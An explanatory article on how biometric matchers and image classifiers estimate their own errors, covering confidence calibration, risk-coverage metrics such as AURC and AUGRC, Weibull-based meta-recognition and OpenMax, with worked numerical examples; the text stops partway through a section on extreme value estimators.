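# How matchers and classifiers estimate their own errors, and whether the estimates hold when the data change

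## Matchers, classifiers and the monitors that judge their outputs

A biometric matcher compares two samples, such as two photographs of a face, two fingerprints or two voice recordings, and returns a number for how similar they are. A classifier takes one input, often an image, and returns a label, along with numbers that show how strongly it favours that label over the others. People use matchers to unlock phones, open border gates and search police databases, and classifiers to sort tissue slides, traffic signs and wildlife photographs. Both make mistakes, and a wrong output usually looks no different from a right one.

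Engineers therefore add a second function that uses the numbers behind each output to estimate whether that output is wrong. Biometrics researchers have called this meta-recognition, since it predicts whether a recognition succeeded; in machine learning it is usually called failure detection or misclassification detection. The word "monitor" covers all of them. The idea dates back to at least 1957, when C. K. Chow was working out when a character-reading machine should reject a character instead of guessing. It is still hard to build a monitor on one collection of data that works when the camera, the hospital or the population changes, and even to measure whether it does.

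### Matchers

In one-to-one verification, a person claims an identity, and the matcher compares a new sample, the probe, with the sample on file for that identity. In one-to-many search, the matcher compares the probe with a gallery of enrolled samples, without a claimed identity, and returns a list of candidates ranked by score. A score from two samples of the same person is a match score, and a score from samples of different people is a non-match score. The operator sets a threshold $\tau$, and any comparison that scores at least $\tau$ counts as a match.

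Two errors are then possible, a false match and a false non-match. The false match rate is the share of different-person comparisons that pass the threshold, and the false non-match rate is the share of same-person comparisons that fall short of it. As the threshold rises, the false match rate falls towards zero and the false non-match rate climbs towards one, according to the *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019) from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs the best-known public tests of matchers. For this reason NIST's *IREX 10*, an evaluation of iris recognition, warns that no single number can describe a matcher's accuracy. Its leaderboard compares how often matchers miss at a fixed false positive rate.

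Searches have their own versions of the two rates. The false positive identification rate is the share of searches for an unenrolled person that return anyone above the threshold, and the false negative identification rate is the share of searches for an enrolled person that fail to return that person. In its fingerprint search test, NIST takes only the highest score from each search for an unenrolled person, because one high score is enough for a false alarm. A larger gallery makes a false alarm more likely. If every comparison has the same false match rate, the false positive identification rate is that rate times the number of people enrolled, according to NIST's *Implications for 1N*.

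The older terms "false acceptance" and "false rejection" are best avoided. Biometric Update's *Standard biometrics vocabulary matters ISO standard update coming* points out that their meaning depends on the claim. For example, if someone truthfully says they have never registered and the matcher wrongly links them to an existing record, the false match leads to a rejection.

Police investigators often search without a score threshold and have an examiner review the candidates. NIST's report on face search (2019) found that for at least 5% of images, the right person often came first on the list, but with a score too weak to distinguish a true match from a false one. A monitor can use more than that one score, for instance by testing with extreme-value statistics whether the best candidate stands out from the rest of the list.

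### Classifiers

A neural-network classifier ends in one raw number per class, the logit $z_c$. The softmax function turns the logits into positive numbers that add up to one:

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The classifier predicts the class with the largest $p_c$, and that value is the softmax confidence. With three classes and logits of 3, 1 and 0, the softmax gives about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, so the classifier predicts the first class with 84% confidence. These values have the form of probabilities, but the formula does not guarantee that predictions made with 84% confidence are right 84% of the time.

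### What a monitor does

*A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) represents a monitor as a function $g(x)$ that assigns a number to each input $x$ and has its own threshold $\tau$. If $g(x) \ge \tau$, the system accepts the classifier's output; otherwise it filters the case out, possibly to a human reviewer. A failure label provides the ground truth for evaluating the monitor. It equals 1 when the classifier's output is wrong and 0 when it is right. Any source can supply $g$, including the softmax confidence, the output of a separate network, or a distance from the training data. For a matcher, $x$ is the probe together with the scores it produced. Some papers use high values for likely error instead of likely success, which only reverses the sign of $g$.

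Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv (2018), in *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers*, argued for splitting a monitor's work into two tasks, ranking and calibration. Ranking means giving correct outputs higher scores than wrong ones. Calibration means making the scores match observed frequencies, so that, for example, 80% of the outputs with 80% confidence are correct.

A monitor can rank outputs well but be poorly calibrated, or the reverse. Suppose a classifier gets eight of ten cases right, and one monitor gives 0.99 to each correct output and 0.97 to each wrong one. Its ranking is perfect, since a threshold of 0.98 separates the errors from the successes, but anyone who reads 0.97 as the probability that an output is correct will be badly misled. Another monitor gives 0.80 to all ten. It is perfectly calibrated on these cases, since 80% of them are right, but its scores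 don't help anyone decide which two to check.

The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts the outputs into bins by confidence, takes in each bin the gap between the average confidence and the share of correct outputs, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin $b$ by its number of cases $n_b$:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\,\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\,\bigr|$$

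*ShiftGuard* (2026), a test of confidence scores for image classifiers, uses 15 bins of equal width. With these bins, the first monitor's ten scores all fall in the top bin. Their average is 0.986 and the accuracy is 0.8, so the ECE is 0.186. The second monitor's ECE is zero.

Ranking is enough for choosing the least certain tenth of cases to send to a specialist. Calibration matters when a decision uses the number itself, as when a clinic weighs the chance of a missed tumour against the drawbacks of a biopsy. Calibration is also easier to repair afterwards. An engineer with labelled data can fit a strictly increasing function that brings the scores into line with the observed frequencies, but because such a function preserves the scores' order, it can't repair a bad ranking. Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve, is the classic method. Two other common measures, the negative log-likelihood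 and the Brier score, combine ranking and calibration in one number, and Jaeger and colleagues advise against using them when the purpose is to catch errors.

### Kinds of distribution shift

Distribution shift is any difference between the data a system is used on and the data it was trained or tuned on. Different kinds of shift cause different problems.

Image corruption is the simplest kind of change in the data. Noise, blur or heavy compression degrades the picture but leaves its content the same. A second kind brings in new sub-classes or new sites, such as a kind of ape missing from the training photographs, tissue slides from another hospital's scanner, or satellite images from another season. In both kinds, the correct label is still one of the classifier's classes.

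When an input belongs to an unknown class, any label the classifier returns is wrong. Jaeger and colleagues give the example of a classifier that tells apes from bears and receives a picture of a meerkat or a house number. The meerkat is the subtler case because it is still an animal in an animal photograph, while the house number is unrelated to the task. A matcher is in the same position when it searches for a person who is not in the gallery, because every name it could return is false.

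Finally, the class proportions can change while each class looks the same as before. Jaeger and colleagues note that the literature uses "subpopulation shift" both for this and for unseen sub-classes, which can cause confusion. Suppose a test for a disease detects 90% of the sick and wrongly flags 5% of the healthy. Two thirds of its positive results are right in a clinic where one patient in ten is sick, but only about one in twelve is right in a screening programme where one person in 200 is sick. No single image in the programme need look unusual. For a matcher, the corresponding change is in the share of probes whose owner is enrolled. The person sought in a police search after a burglary may well be in the gallery, while almost nobody who passes an airport watchlist camera is on the list.

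### An unusual input is not the same as an error

Out-of-distribution detection, a large branch of research, develops functions that flag inputs unlike the training data. The stated purpose of many of its papers is to catch the classifier's errors. Jaeger and colleagues object that these papers instead test whether the function separates familiar data from unfamiliar data, regardless of whether the classifier was right. A photograph of an ape breed absent from the training data is unfamiliar, but if the classifier labels it "ape", there is no error to catch. An ordinary photograph of a bear counts as familiar even if the classifier labels it "ape", so a function scores better on the test if it doesn't flag the error.

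In an invented example, a classifier labels 1,000 images, 100 of which show new breeds. It mislabels 20 of those 100 and 45 of the 900 familiar images, so it makes 65 errors, a rate of 6.5%. A perfect detector of unfamiliar images would reject all 100 images of new breeds, including the 80 that the classifier labeled correctly, and the error rate on the remaining 900 would be 5%. A monitor that ranked errors perfectly could remove all 65 errors by rejecting the same number of images.

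Real classifiers handle many unusual inputs well. Jaeger and colleagues tested a vision transformer, a common type of image network, on small photographs from the ten-class CIFAR-10 collection, degraded by 15 kinds of corruption at five strengths. With softmax confidence as the monitor, the error rate among accepted images, averaged over all thresholds, was just under 1%. For the average to be that low, the classifier must have labelled at least 86% of the degraded images correctly.

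Unknown classes are the exception, because the classifier misclassifies every input that belongs to one. When Jaeger and colleagues test monitors on unknown classes, they exclude the classifier's mistakes on familiar images, so that the result reflects how well the monitor catches the new classes.

### Scoring a monitor: ten predictions

Most measures of ranking start from a list of $N$ test cases with known answers, ordered from highest to lowest confidence. The error $e_i$ is 1 if the output for the case at rank $i$ is wrong and 0 if it is right.

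AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen correct output has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. With $n_c$ correct and $n_w$ wrong outputs,

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{n_c\, n_w} \sum_{i\ \text{correct}} \; \sum_{j\ \text{wrong}} \mathbb{1}[\,g(x_i) > g(x_j)\,]$$

with a tie counting as one half. A perfect ranking scores 1 and a coin toss 0.5.

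The risk-coverage curve is closer to how people use a monitor. If the system accepts only the $k$ most confident cases, its coverage is $k/N$ and its selective risk is the error rate among those $k$:

$$R_k = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} e_i$$

Geifman and colleagues drew this curve for a network on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, with softmax confidence as the monitor. The error rate was about 29% at full coverage and fell to about 6% when the system rejected the half of the images with the lowest confidence scores.

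To condense the curve into one number they averaged it over all coverages. That is the area under the risk-coverage curve, AURC, and lower is better:

$$\text{AURC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} R_k$$

Even a perfect monitor has an AURC above zero, since at full coverage it must accept the errors too. With $m$ errors, all at the bottom of the list, the best possible value is

$$\text{AURC}^{*} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \frac{i}{N-m+i}$$

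and the excess AURC is the difference, $\text{AURC} - \text{AURC}^{*}$.

The newest of these measures comes from Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*. It replaces the selective risk with a generalized risk, which divides the accepted errors by all $N$ cases instead of by the accepted ones:

$$G_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{k} e_i, \qquad \text{AUGRC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} G_k$$

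Now take ten predictions with errors at ranks 4 and 9.

| Rank $k$ | Output | Selective risk $R_k$ | Generalized risk $G_k$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | right | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | right | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | wrong | 0.250 | 0.1 |
| 5 | right | 0.200 | 0.1 |
| 6 | right | 0.167 | 0.1 |
| 7 | right | 0.143 | 0.1 |
| 8 | right | 0.125 | 0.1 |
| 9 | wrong | 0.222 | 0.2 |
| 10 | right | 0.200 | 0.2 |
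| Average | | 0.131 | 0.09 |

The 8 right and 2 wrong outputs form 8 × 2 = 16 right-wrong pairs. Three right outputs rank above the error at rank 4 and seven rank above the error at rank 9, so the AUROC is 10/16 = 0.625. The column averages give an AURC of about 0.131 and an AUGRC of 0.09. A perfect monitor would have put the errors at ranks 9 and 10, for an AURC of (1/9 + 2/10)/10, or about 0.031, so the excess AURC is about 0.100.

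Two details of the computation can change these figures. Geifman and colleagues also give an approximation for the best value, $r + (1-r)\ln(1-r)$, where $r$ is the classifier's error rate. On their 10,000 CIFAR-100 images it gave 0.04800, against 0.04802 for the exact sum, but on ten cases it gives 0.021 instead of 0.031. The second detail is that if several cases share a score, their order in the file would affect the AURC, so *ShiftGuard* takes the expected risk under a random order within each tied group.

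### When a monitor changes the classifier

AUROC measures only how well a monitor ranks a classifier's predictions. This is harmless when the monitors being compared all judge the same classifier, but many do not. Some require an extra term in the classifier's training, and others alter its predictions when it runs, so each of these monitors is tested on a different set of errors. Jaeger and colleagues use an illustrated example to show that identical confidence scores can produce very different AUROCs, and that the monitor whose training made the classifier worse can get the highest AUROC if the extra errors are easy to spot.

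The ten predictions show it too. Each row of the following table is a different outcome for ten cases in order of confidence.

| Ranks of the errors | Accuracy | AUROC | AURC | Excess AURC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 9 | 80% | 0.625 | 0.131 | 0.100 | 0.09 |
| 4, 9, 10 | 70% | 0.810 | 0.141 | 0.076 | 0.10 |
| 6, 7 | 80% | 0.625 | 0.112 | 0.081 | 0.09 |
| 1, 10 | 80% | 0.500 | 0.303 | 0.272 | 0.11 |
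| 4, 5, 6 | 70% | 0.429 | 0.259 | 0.194 | 0.18 |

The second row differs from the first only in that the classifier also gets its least confident case wrong. AUROC rises from 0.625 to 0.810, but no user is better off, since the system lets through at least as many errors as before at every threshold. AURC and AUGRC both get worse, as they should. Excess AURC, which is AURC minus its best possible value, improves because that best value rises from 0.031 to 0.065, more than AURC itself rises.

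ConfidNet is an add-on network that learns to predict the probability a classifier gives to the true class. Its inventors reported a better AUROC on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 than for Monte Carlo dropout, which runs the classifier many times with random parts switched off and averages the answers. Jaeger and colleagues reproduced that advantage, but they also found that dropout made the classifier itself more accurate. On AURC, where lower is better, the order flipped, with 0.0670 for dropout and 0.0727 for ConfidNet on CIFAR-100 and a very small difference on CIFAR-10. They concluded that a single score should cover both the classifier's accuracy and the monitor's ranking, and recommended AURC.

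### From AURC to AUGRC

Two years later some of the same researchers withdrew that recommendation. Traub and colleagues, whose senior author is Jaeger, accept that one score should cover both aspects but argue that AURC combines them badly. An error at rank $t$ counts towards the selective risk at every coverage from $t$ onwards, and each time it is divided by the number of cases covered, so it adds most when few cases are covered. Its contribution to AURC is $\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=t}^{N}\frac{1}{k}$, which grows steeply towards the top of the list. Its contribution to AUGRC is $(N-t+1)/N^2$, which falls linearly with rank. In a test of 10,000 cases, an error at the very top weighs about 14 times as much as one in the middle under AURC, and twice as much under AUGRC.

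The last three rows of the table show the consequences. Errors at ranks 6 and 7 give the same accuracy and AUROC as errors at 4 and 9, but a lower AURC. The outcome with errors at 4, 5 and 6 has a better (lower) AURC than the one with errors at 1 and 10, 0.259 against 0.303, even though its accuracy and AUROC are both worse. AUGRC puts these two in the sensible order, with the outcome with errors at 1 and 10 first.

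Traub and colleagues found such a reversal in real data. On CIFAR-10, DeepGamblers, which trains the classifier with an extra output for abstaining, had higher accuracy and better ranking than a dropout-based monitor, but a worse AURC. The cause was a handful of confident errors out of 446. The images behind these top errors included ambiguous pictures and wrongly labelled ones, so AURC may partly measure labelling mistakes in the test set. In a comparison of 13 monitors on six data sets, switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three monitors on five of the data sets.

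AUGRC also has a plain meaning. Draw one case at random and use the confidence of a second random case as the threshold. AUGRC is the probability that the first case is wrong and gets through anyway. The first case is wrong with probability $1-a$, where $a$ is the accuracy. If the second is wrong as well, the first outranks it half the time; if the second is right, the first outranks it with probability $1-\text{AUROC}$. Hence

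$$\text{AUGRC} = a(1-a)(1-\text{AUROC}) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-a)^2$$

which falls whenever accuracy or AUROC rises. For the ten predictions it gives 0.08 instead of 0.09. The plain average over ten coverages always accepts the case that sets the threshold, which adds $(1-a)/2N$, a difference that vanishes in large test sets.

The same formula limits what AUGRC can add. If two monitors judge the same unchanged classifier, $a$ is fixed, and AUGRC ranks them exactly as AUROC does. AUGRC is useful when the monitor and the classifier change together. *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026), a study of abstention in rare-disease diagnosis, confirmed the formula on its own runs to within 0.00001 and therefore did not count AUGRC as a separate check on its results.

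In *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator*, Cattelan and Silva (2023) instead divide the excess AURC by that of a random monitor, whose AURC equals the classifier's error rate, so that a perfect monitor scores 0 and a random one scores 1. This makes results from different classifiers easier to compare. But for any given classifier the score is just AURC rescaled, and Traub and colleagues object that it still puts too much weight on confident errors.

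AURC is still widely used, and *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) calls it a popular summary. However, *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) points out that estimates from small test sets can be biased and noisy. The result of a comparison can also depend on the range of coverages included in the average. *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* (2026) tried to reproduce a claim about which signals reveal a language model's errors, computing the area both over the full curve and up to a coverage of 73.7%. The claim failed on the panel of models as a whole either way, but for one combination of model and test set it held over the shorter range and failed over the full one.

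All the ranking measures above also count every error equally unless someone weights errors by how serious they are. *UtilityBench* (2026) proves that two systems can have the same selective risk at every coverage, and so the same AURC and excess AURC, while one makes far more serious errors. A clinic or border agency that knows its threshold and how serious each kind of error is will learn more from the errors at that threshold than from any area under a curve.

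## Testing whether the best match stands out from the other scores

When a matcher searches a gallery with one sample per person, at most one score is a match score, and the rest come from comparing the probe with the wrong people. Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues (2010), in *Meta-Recognition*, built a monitor based on this imbalance. Several hundred non-match scores are enough to estimate fairly well how high the wrong candidates tend to score for that probe, whereas a single match score is almost useless for estimating how match scores vary. If the top candidate is the right person, the top score should be an outlier relative to the non-match scores.

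The monitor thus tests the null hypothesis that the search failed, meaning that the top score belongs to the same non-match distribution as the scores below it. If the test rejects that hypothesis, the monitor predicts success. Unlike monitors that learn which score patterns accompany mistakes, it needs no labelled examples of past errors.

### The test, step by step

The algorithm sorts the scores from one search and keeps the $n$ largest, $s_1, \dots, s_n$. It sets $s_1$ aside and fits a Weibull distribution to the rest. The Weibull is a two-parameter curve, common in engineering as a model of when parts fail, with the cumulative distribution function (CDF)

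$$W(s) = 1 - e^{-(s/\lambda)^k}$$

where $\lambda$ sets the scale of the scores and a larger $k$ means that they lie closer together. The monitor predicts success if $W(s_1) > \delta$. Scheirer and colleagues often got good results with $\delta = 1 - 10^{-8}$. Solving for the score gives a cut-off for each probe:

$$s^{*} = \lambda\,\bigl(-\ln(1-\delta)\bigr)^{1/k} \approx \lambda \cdot 18.42^{1/k}$$

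The fit leaves out the top score because a true match would stretch the distribution towards itself and so look less unusual.

In this invented example, all of a matcher's fits have $k = 12$, so the cut-off is about 1.275 times $\lambda$. A sharp probe gives $\lambda = 0.42$, with most of the retained scores between 0.33 and 0.46. A blurred probe gives $\lambda = 0.30$. The last column shows the result of using a fixed threshold of 0.45.

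| Probe | $\lambda$ | Cut-off | Top score | Outlier test | Fixed threshold of 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sharp | 0.42 | 0.535 | 0.61 | success | accept |
| Sharp | 0.42 | 0.535 | 0.50 | failure | accept |
| Blurred | 0.30 | 0.382 | 0.43 | success | reject |
| Blurred | 0.30 | 0.382 | 0.36 | failure | reject |

The second and third rows show why the test is useful. A score of 0.50 does not stand out for a probe whose wrong candidates reach 0.46, but 0.43 is far above the highest score expected from the blurred probe's wrong candidates.

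The cut-off depends on the spread of the scores as well as their level. With $\lambda$ still at 0.42, a narrower fitted distribution ($k = 20$) lowers the cut-off to 0.486, so the score of 0.50 passes. A wider one ($k = 6$) raises the cut-off to 0.683, so even 0.61 fails.

A $\delta$ of $1 - 10^{-8}$ is much stricter than an ordinary 1% significance level, which would not work here. The top score is chosen because it is the largest, so it tends to lie far out even when it is a non-match. The largest of 75 draws from one distribution exceeds that distribution's 99th percentile about 53% of the time. But 74 scores are too few to check whether the Weibull curve is accurate at a level of one in 100 million, so it is safer to treat $\delta$ as a setting to tune on real searches than as an error rate.

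### Does extreme value theory justify the Weibull?

Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that deals with unusually large or small observations. Its central result, the Fisher-Tippett theorem, concerns the maximum of many independent draws from one distribution. If the maximum, suitably rescaled, converges to a limiting distribution as the number of draws grows, that limit is a Gumbel, Fréchet or reversed Weibull distribution. The generalized extreme value (GEV) distribution combines all three families in one formula. As with the central limit theorem, one does not need to know the distribution the draws came from.

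Scheirer and colleagues acknowledge that this theorem does not automatically apply to the top of a score list, since the largest draws from any distribution still follow that distribution. They therefore imagine dividing the gallery into subsets, which they call portfolios, and taking the best score from each. Those scores are maxima, so they should follow an extreme value distribution if the portfolios are large enough. In their account, the top of the full list consists of the best of these maxima.

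The last step is weak because the largest scores overall need not be the portfolio maxima. Suppose three portfolios hold the non-match scores 0.44, 0.41 and 0.20; 0.35, 0.30 and 0.22; and 0.33, 0.28 and 0.25. The portfolio maxima are 0.44, 0.35 and 0.33, but the three largest scores are 0.44, 0.41 and 0.35. The same problem arises on a realistic scale, such as when 517 scores are divided into 75 portfolios to explain the top 75. About a third of the portfolios then contribute nothing to the top 75. Each portfolio also holds only about seven scores, which is few for a theorem about very large samples.

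Statisticians have a different theorem for the largest values of a single sample. Above a high enough threshold $u$, the excesses $y = s - u$ approximately follow a generalized Pareto distribution,

$$H(y) = 1 - \left(1 + \frac{\xi y}{\sigma}\right)^{-1/\xi}$$

with scale $\sigma$ and shape $\xi$. Vignotto and Engelke (2018), in *Extreme Value Theory for Open Set Classification*, raised this objection against the Extreme Value Machine, a classifier that fits an extreme value distribution to the $k$ largest values of a sample (negated distances, in its case). They argue that such a fit should use the generalized Pareto. The same reasoning applies to the top $n$ scores of a search. *Sparse Representation-based Open Set Recognition* (2017) had already chosen the generalized Pareto because a GEV fit requires dividing the data into blocks and modelling the maximum of each. The generalized Pareto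 has a difficulty of its own, which is where to put $u$. *C2AE* (2019), a method for detecting unknown classes, estimates it from the average excess over each candidate threshold.

For maxima of scores with an upper limit $b$, the theorem gives the reversed Weibull, $\exp\{-((b-s)/\sigma)^{\alpha}\}$ for $s < b$. The ordinary Weibull is the limit for minima with a lower bound, which would suit a matcher that reports distances. Scheirer and colleagues tried the ordinary Weibull, the reversed Weibull and the GEV on two face matchers. The two Weibulls performed similarly, and both were clearly better than the GEV. The theorem cannot explain why the GEV did worse, since the GEV family includes the reversed Weibull. A more likely reason is that the GEV has an additional parameter to estimate from the same few scores.

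The assumption that scores are independent draws from one distribution is also doubtful. Scheirer and colleagues relax it to exchangeability, which means that the order of the scores does not matter, and cite a result that the limiting distribution is then at most a mixture of extreme value distributions. But a mixture of Weibulls is generally not a Weibull. In *Modeling the upper tail of the distribution of facial recognition non-match scores*, Hunter (2016) fitted a form of the generalized Pareto distribution to face recognition scores and found that gender, glasses and age difference strongly influence the tail. For a probe with glasses, gallery photographs with and without glasses may therefore produce different tails, but the test treats them as one.

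Dependence between scores also reduces the information in them. Extreme value theory describes this with an extremal index $\theta$ between 0 and 1. The largest of $n$ dependent scores behaves roughly like the largest of $n\theta$ independent ones, so with $\theta = 0.5$ a list of 500 scores is equivalent to about 250 independent scores.

Given these objections, the Weibull is a convenient curve, and the case for using it depends on how well it predicts errors, because the theorem does not establish that it is the right one.

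### How well it predicted failures

Scheirer and colleagues tested the monitor on faces, fingerprints, objects and photographs. Their data included BSSR1, a collection of matcher scores published by NIST; FERET, a set of face photographs; and ALOI, a set of pictures of objects under changing light. They matched the FERET faces with EBGM, which compares facial landmarks, and recognized objects with SIFT, which compares local image features.

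| Data set | Matching task | Searches | Top candidate wrong | Tail size $n$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BSSR1 | Faces, two matchers | 517 each | 55 and 81 | 75 |
| BSSR1 | Fingerprints, left and right index finger | 517 each | 69 and 36 | 75 |
| FERET | Faces, EBGM | 1,204 | 269 | 200 |
| ALOI | Objects, SIFT | 500 | 273 | 25 to 200 |
| Corel Relevants | Photographs, four retrieval methods | 1,624 each | 264 to 508 | 25 |

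They summarized each test in an error trade-off curve. The monitor's false accept rate is the share of failed searches that it classifies as successes, and its miss detection rate is the share of successful searches that it classifies as failures. Changing $\delta$ lowers one rate and raises the other. Both rates describe the monitor's errors and are separate from the matcher's own false match and false non-match rates.

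On FERET, the two rates were equal at roughly 10% with the Weibull test and at 20% with a plain threshold on the top score. T-norm, which rescales the top score by the average and spread of the other scores, did better than the plain threshold but worse than the Weibull test along the whole curve. Since T-norm also uses the other scores, the Weibull test's advantage over the plain threshold does not come only from looking at more scores.

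EBGM put the wrong person first in 22% of the 1,204 searches. A monitor that rejected 10% of the right answers and accepted 10% of the wrong ones would accept about 842 right answers and 27 wrong ones, an error rate of 3.1% among accepted searches. It would send the other 94 right answers to a human reviewer. If both rates were 20%, the monitor would accept about 748 right answers and 54 wrong ones, raising the error rate to 6.7%.

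These figures are hard to apply to other uses for two reasons. The FERET curve uses the best of the tail sizes tried, but a real operator would have to choose $n$ before seeing the results. The failures also appear to be searches in which the right person was enrolled but did not rank first, so the tests on BSSR1 and FERET do not show how often the monitor would raise a false alarm on a watchlist camera, where hardly any probe has a match in the gallery.

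Scheirer and colleagues say the choice of $n$ is very important for accuracy and report that the best value grows with the gallery. If $n$ is too small, there are too few scores to fit, and if it is too large, the fit includes ordinary low scores that give little information about the strongest wrong candidates. The best $n$ they report is 14.5% of the list in BSSR1 (75 scores) but half of it in the photograph tests (25 scores).

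The same fit can also put scores from different matchers on a common scale before a system combines them, as Scheirer, Rocha and colleagues showed in *Robust Fusion* (2010).

### Which changes the fit absorbs, and which defeat it

The test's formula implies that the monitor's decision changes little or not at all when a change in quality, sensor or matcher version moves the match score and the non-match scores together. If a new camera multiplies every score by 0.7, the fitted $\lambda$ falls by the same factor, $k$ stays the same, and the decision does not change. If the camera subtracts a constant from every score, the decision changes very little, because $k$ falls as the scores become more spread out relative to their level. In the invented example, subtracting 0.10 from every score would lower the cut-off from 0.535 to about 0.44.

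No experiment in *Meta-Recognition* compares clean and degraded versions of the same probes, so this remains a deduction. Gibert, Patel and Chellappa (2015) tested a related method in *Sequential Score Adaptation with Extreme Value Theory for Robust Railway Track Inspection*, which looks for defective rail fasteners in images taken from a moving vehicle. Light and clutter change slowly along a track, so false alarms come in clusters. Their method refits the tail in a window around each image and blends it with a tail learned from training data. At a false alarm rate of 0.1%, it raised the share of defects found on 85 miles of track from 95.40% to 99.26%. Like meta-recognition, it judges each score against others from the same conditions, but those scores come from neighbouring images instead of a gallery.

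Other changes break the assumptions of the test. The following cases are again deductions from the algorithm:

- **Look-alikes and relatives.** If an unenrolled person's twin is in the gallery, the twin's score stands out and the monitor predicts success. If both twins are enrolled, the wrong twin's high score enters the fit, raises the cut-off, and can make a correct result look like a failure.
- **Several photographs of one person.** With four enrolled images of the right person, up to three match scores end up in a fit meant for non-match scores. Keeping only each person's best score avoids this.
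- **Small galleries.** An office door system with 20 enrolled people has hardly any tail to fit. Gibert and colleagues describe the same problem in short windows. Five scores are too few to estimate both parameters of a generalized Pareto, and the resulting threshold varied so much that a fixed one did better. They therefore set $\xi = 0$, which leaves an exponential curve with one parameter.

The most serious case is a match score that falls into the non-match range, which severe image degradation can cause. Pangelinan, Bhatta and colleagues (2026), in *Rank-1 Identity Consensus Predicts Gallery Enrollment in 1:N Face Matching*, degraded police-style photographs and searched galleries of 2,500 to about 12,900 people. They set a score threshold of 0.495 on good images. With probes reduced to 14 × 14 pixels, it accepted at most 1.7% of enrolled people. Even after they re-tuned the threshold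 for each condition, it was right about only 63% to 72% of enrolled probes and a similar share of unenrolled ones, because the match scores had fallen into the non-match range. Among the enrolled probes that passed the re-tuned threshold, the top candidate was the right person only 66% to 84% of the time.

A per-probe cut-off could in principle do better than even the re-tuned threshold, which is the same for every probe in a given condition. But no test on the scores can recover a correct match that no longer ranks first; it can only reject the result. Pangelinan and colleagues suspect that extreme-value methods are sensitive to the same changes in quality and gallery, though they did not test one. Their own monitor does not use the scores, and accepts a result only if ten separately trained matchers rank the same person first. On the smallest images it accepted 28% to 46% of enrolled probes,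 and 97% to 99% of those were identified correctly. They tested it on images from a single demographic group, which they degraded artificially.

The gallery can change as well as the probe. Sgroi (2013) cites evidence that the demographic composition of the non-match scores affects both a matcher's measured performance and the choice of threshold. Unlike a threshold set in advance, a per-probe fit reflects who is in the gallery at the time of the search, but it still treats everyone in the gallery as drawn from one population.

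### OpenMax: the test moves into neural networks

Bendale and Boult (2015), in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, explain why testing whether the largest of a classifier's scores, or logits, stands out from the rest would not work. Logits are not independent. For example, a photograph of a hammerhead shark also raises the logits of other sharks and of whales. The test would also fail on "fooling" images, which are patterns that mean nothing to a person but are generated to give one class a very high score. The top logit for such an image stands out strongly, so the test would wrongly predict success.

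Their method, OpenMax, therefore uses distances to detect outliers. It compares an input's whole list of logits, which they call the activation vector, with the average vector for each class. Before deployment, OpenMax computes these averages from the correctly classified training images, measures how far each image lies from its class average, and fits a Weibull distribution to the 20 largest distances in each class. For a new input at distance $d_j$ from the average of class $j$, the Weibull CDF $W_j(d_j)$ estimates the probability that the input is an outlier for that class.

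OpenMax then moves part of each leading class's logit to a new class, "unknown". For the class at rank $i$ among the $\alpha$ highest logits, the weight and the revised logit are

$$\omega_i = 1 - \frac{\alpha - i}{\alpha}\,W_i(d_i), \qquad \hat v_i = \omega_i v_i$$

and the unknown class receives everything taken from the others, $\hat v_0 = \sum_i (1-\omega_i)\,v_i$. A softmax over the revised logits and $\hat v_0$ gives the final probabilities. The system rejects the input if "unknown" wins or if the largest probability is below a threshold. The formula printed in the paper has $1 - W_i$ in place of $W_i$. Taken literally, it would leave the scores of the most distant inputs unchanged, which contradicts the description around it.

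In the earlier example, three classes had logits 3, 1 and 0, and softmax gave the first class 84%. With $\alpha = 3$ and an input far from the averages of the first two classes ($W = 0.9$ for both), OpenMax revises the logits to 1.2, 0.7 and 0 and gives the unknown class a logit of 2.1. The unknown class then has a probability of 56%, against 23% for the first class, so OpenMax rejects the input. If the input is typical, with $W = 0.05$ for both classes, the first class has a probability of 79%.

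Bendale and Boult tested OpenMax on AlexNet, an image classifier with 1,000 classes. They used 50,000 ordinary images, 15,000 images from classes the network had never seen and 15,000 fooling images. When each method used its best threshold, OpenMax handled 3,450 more of the 80,000 images correctly than a threshold on softmax confidence did, a gain of 4.3 percentage points. It did particularly well on fooling images. When the fit used more than 20 distances, OpenMax rejected more unknown and fooling images, but also more ordinary ones, and its overall score fell.

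OpenMax had the most trouble rejecting unknown classes that closely resembled known ones. Bendale and Boult report that it is unlikely to reject a fine-grained variant of a known class, such as an unfamiliar kind of shark. They also noticed that it often rejected images of known classes that the network had misclassified, especially images with several objects. Their experiments tested the rejection of unknown classes and did not measure how well OpenMax ranks errors on known ones.

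Unlike the matcher's monitor, which fits a new distribution for every probe under the conditions of that search, OpenMax fits its distributions once, on training images. If a new camera moves every activation vector away from the class averages, all the distances grow. OpenMax does not correct for this change, so it could reject images that the classifier still labels correctly.

Vignotto and Engelke kept the per-input fit. One of their two methods measures the distance from a new input to every training example, takes the $k$ smallest distances $D_1, \dots, D_k$, and compares them with the next one:

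$$\hat\xi = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \ln\frac{D_i}{D_{k+1}}$$

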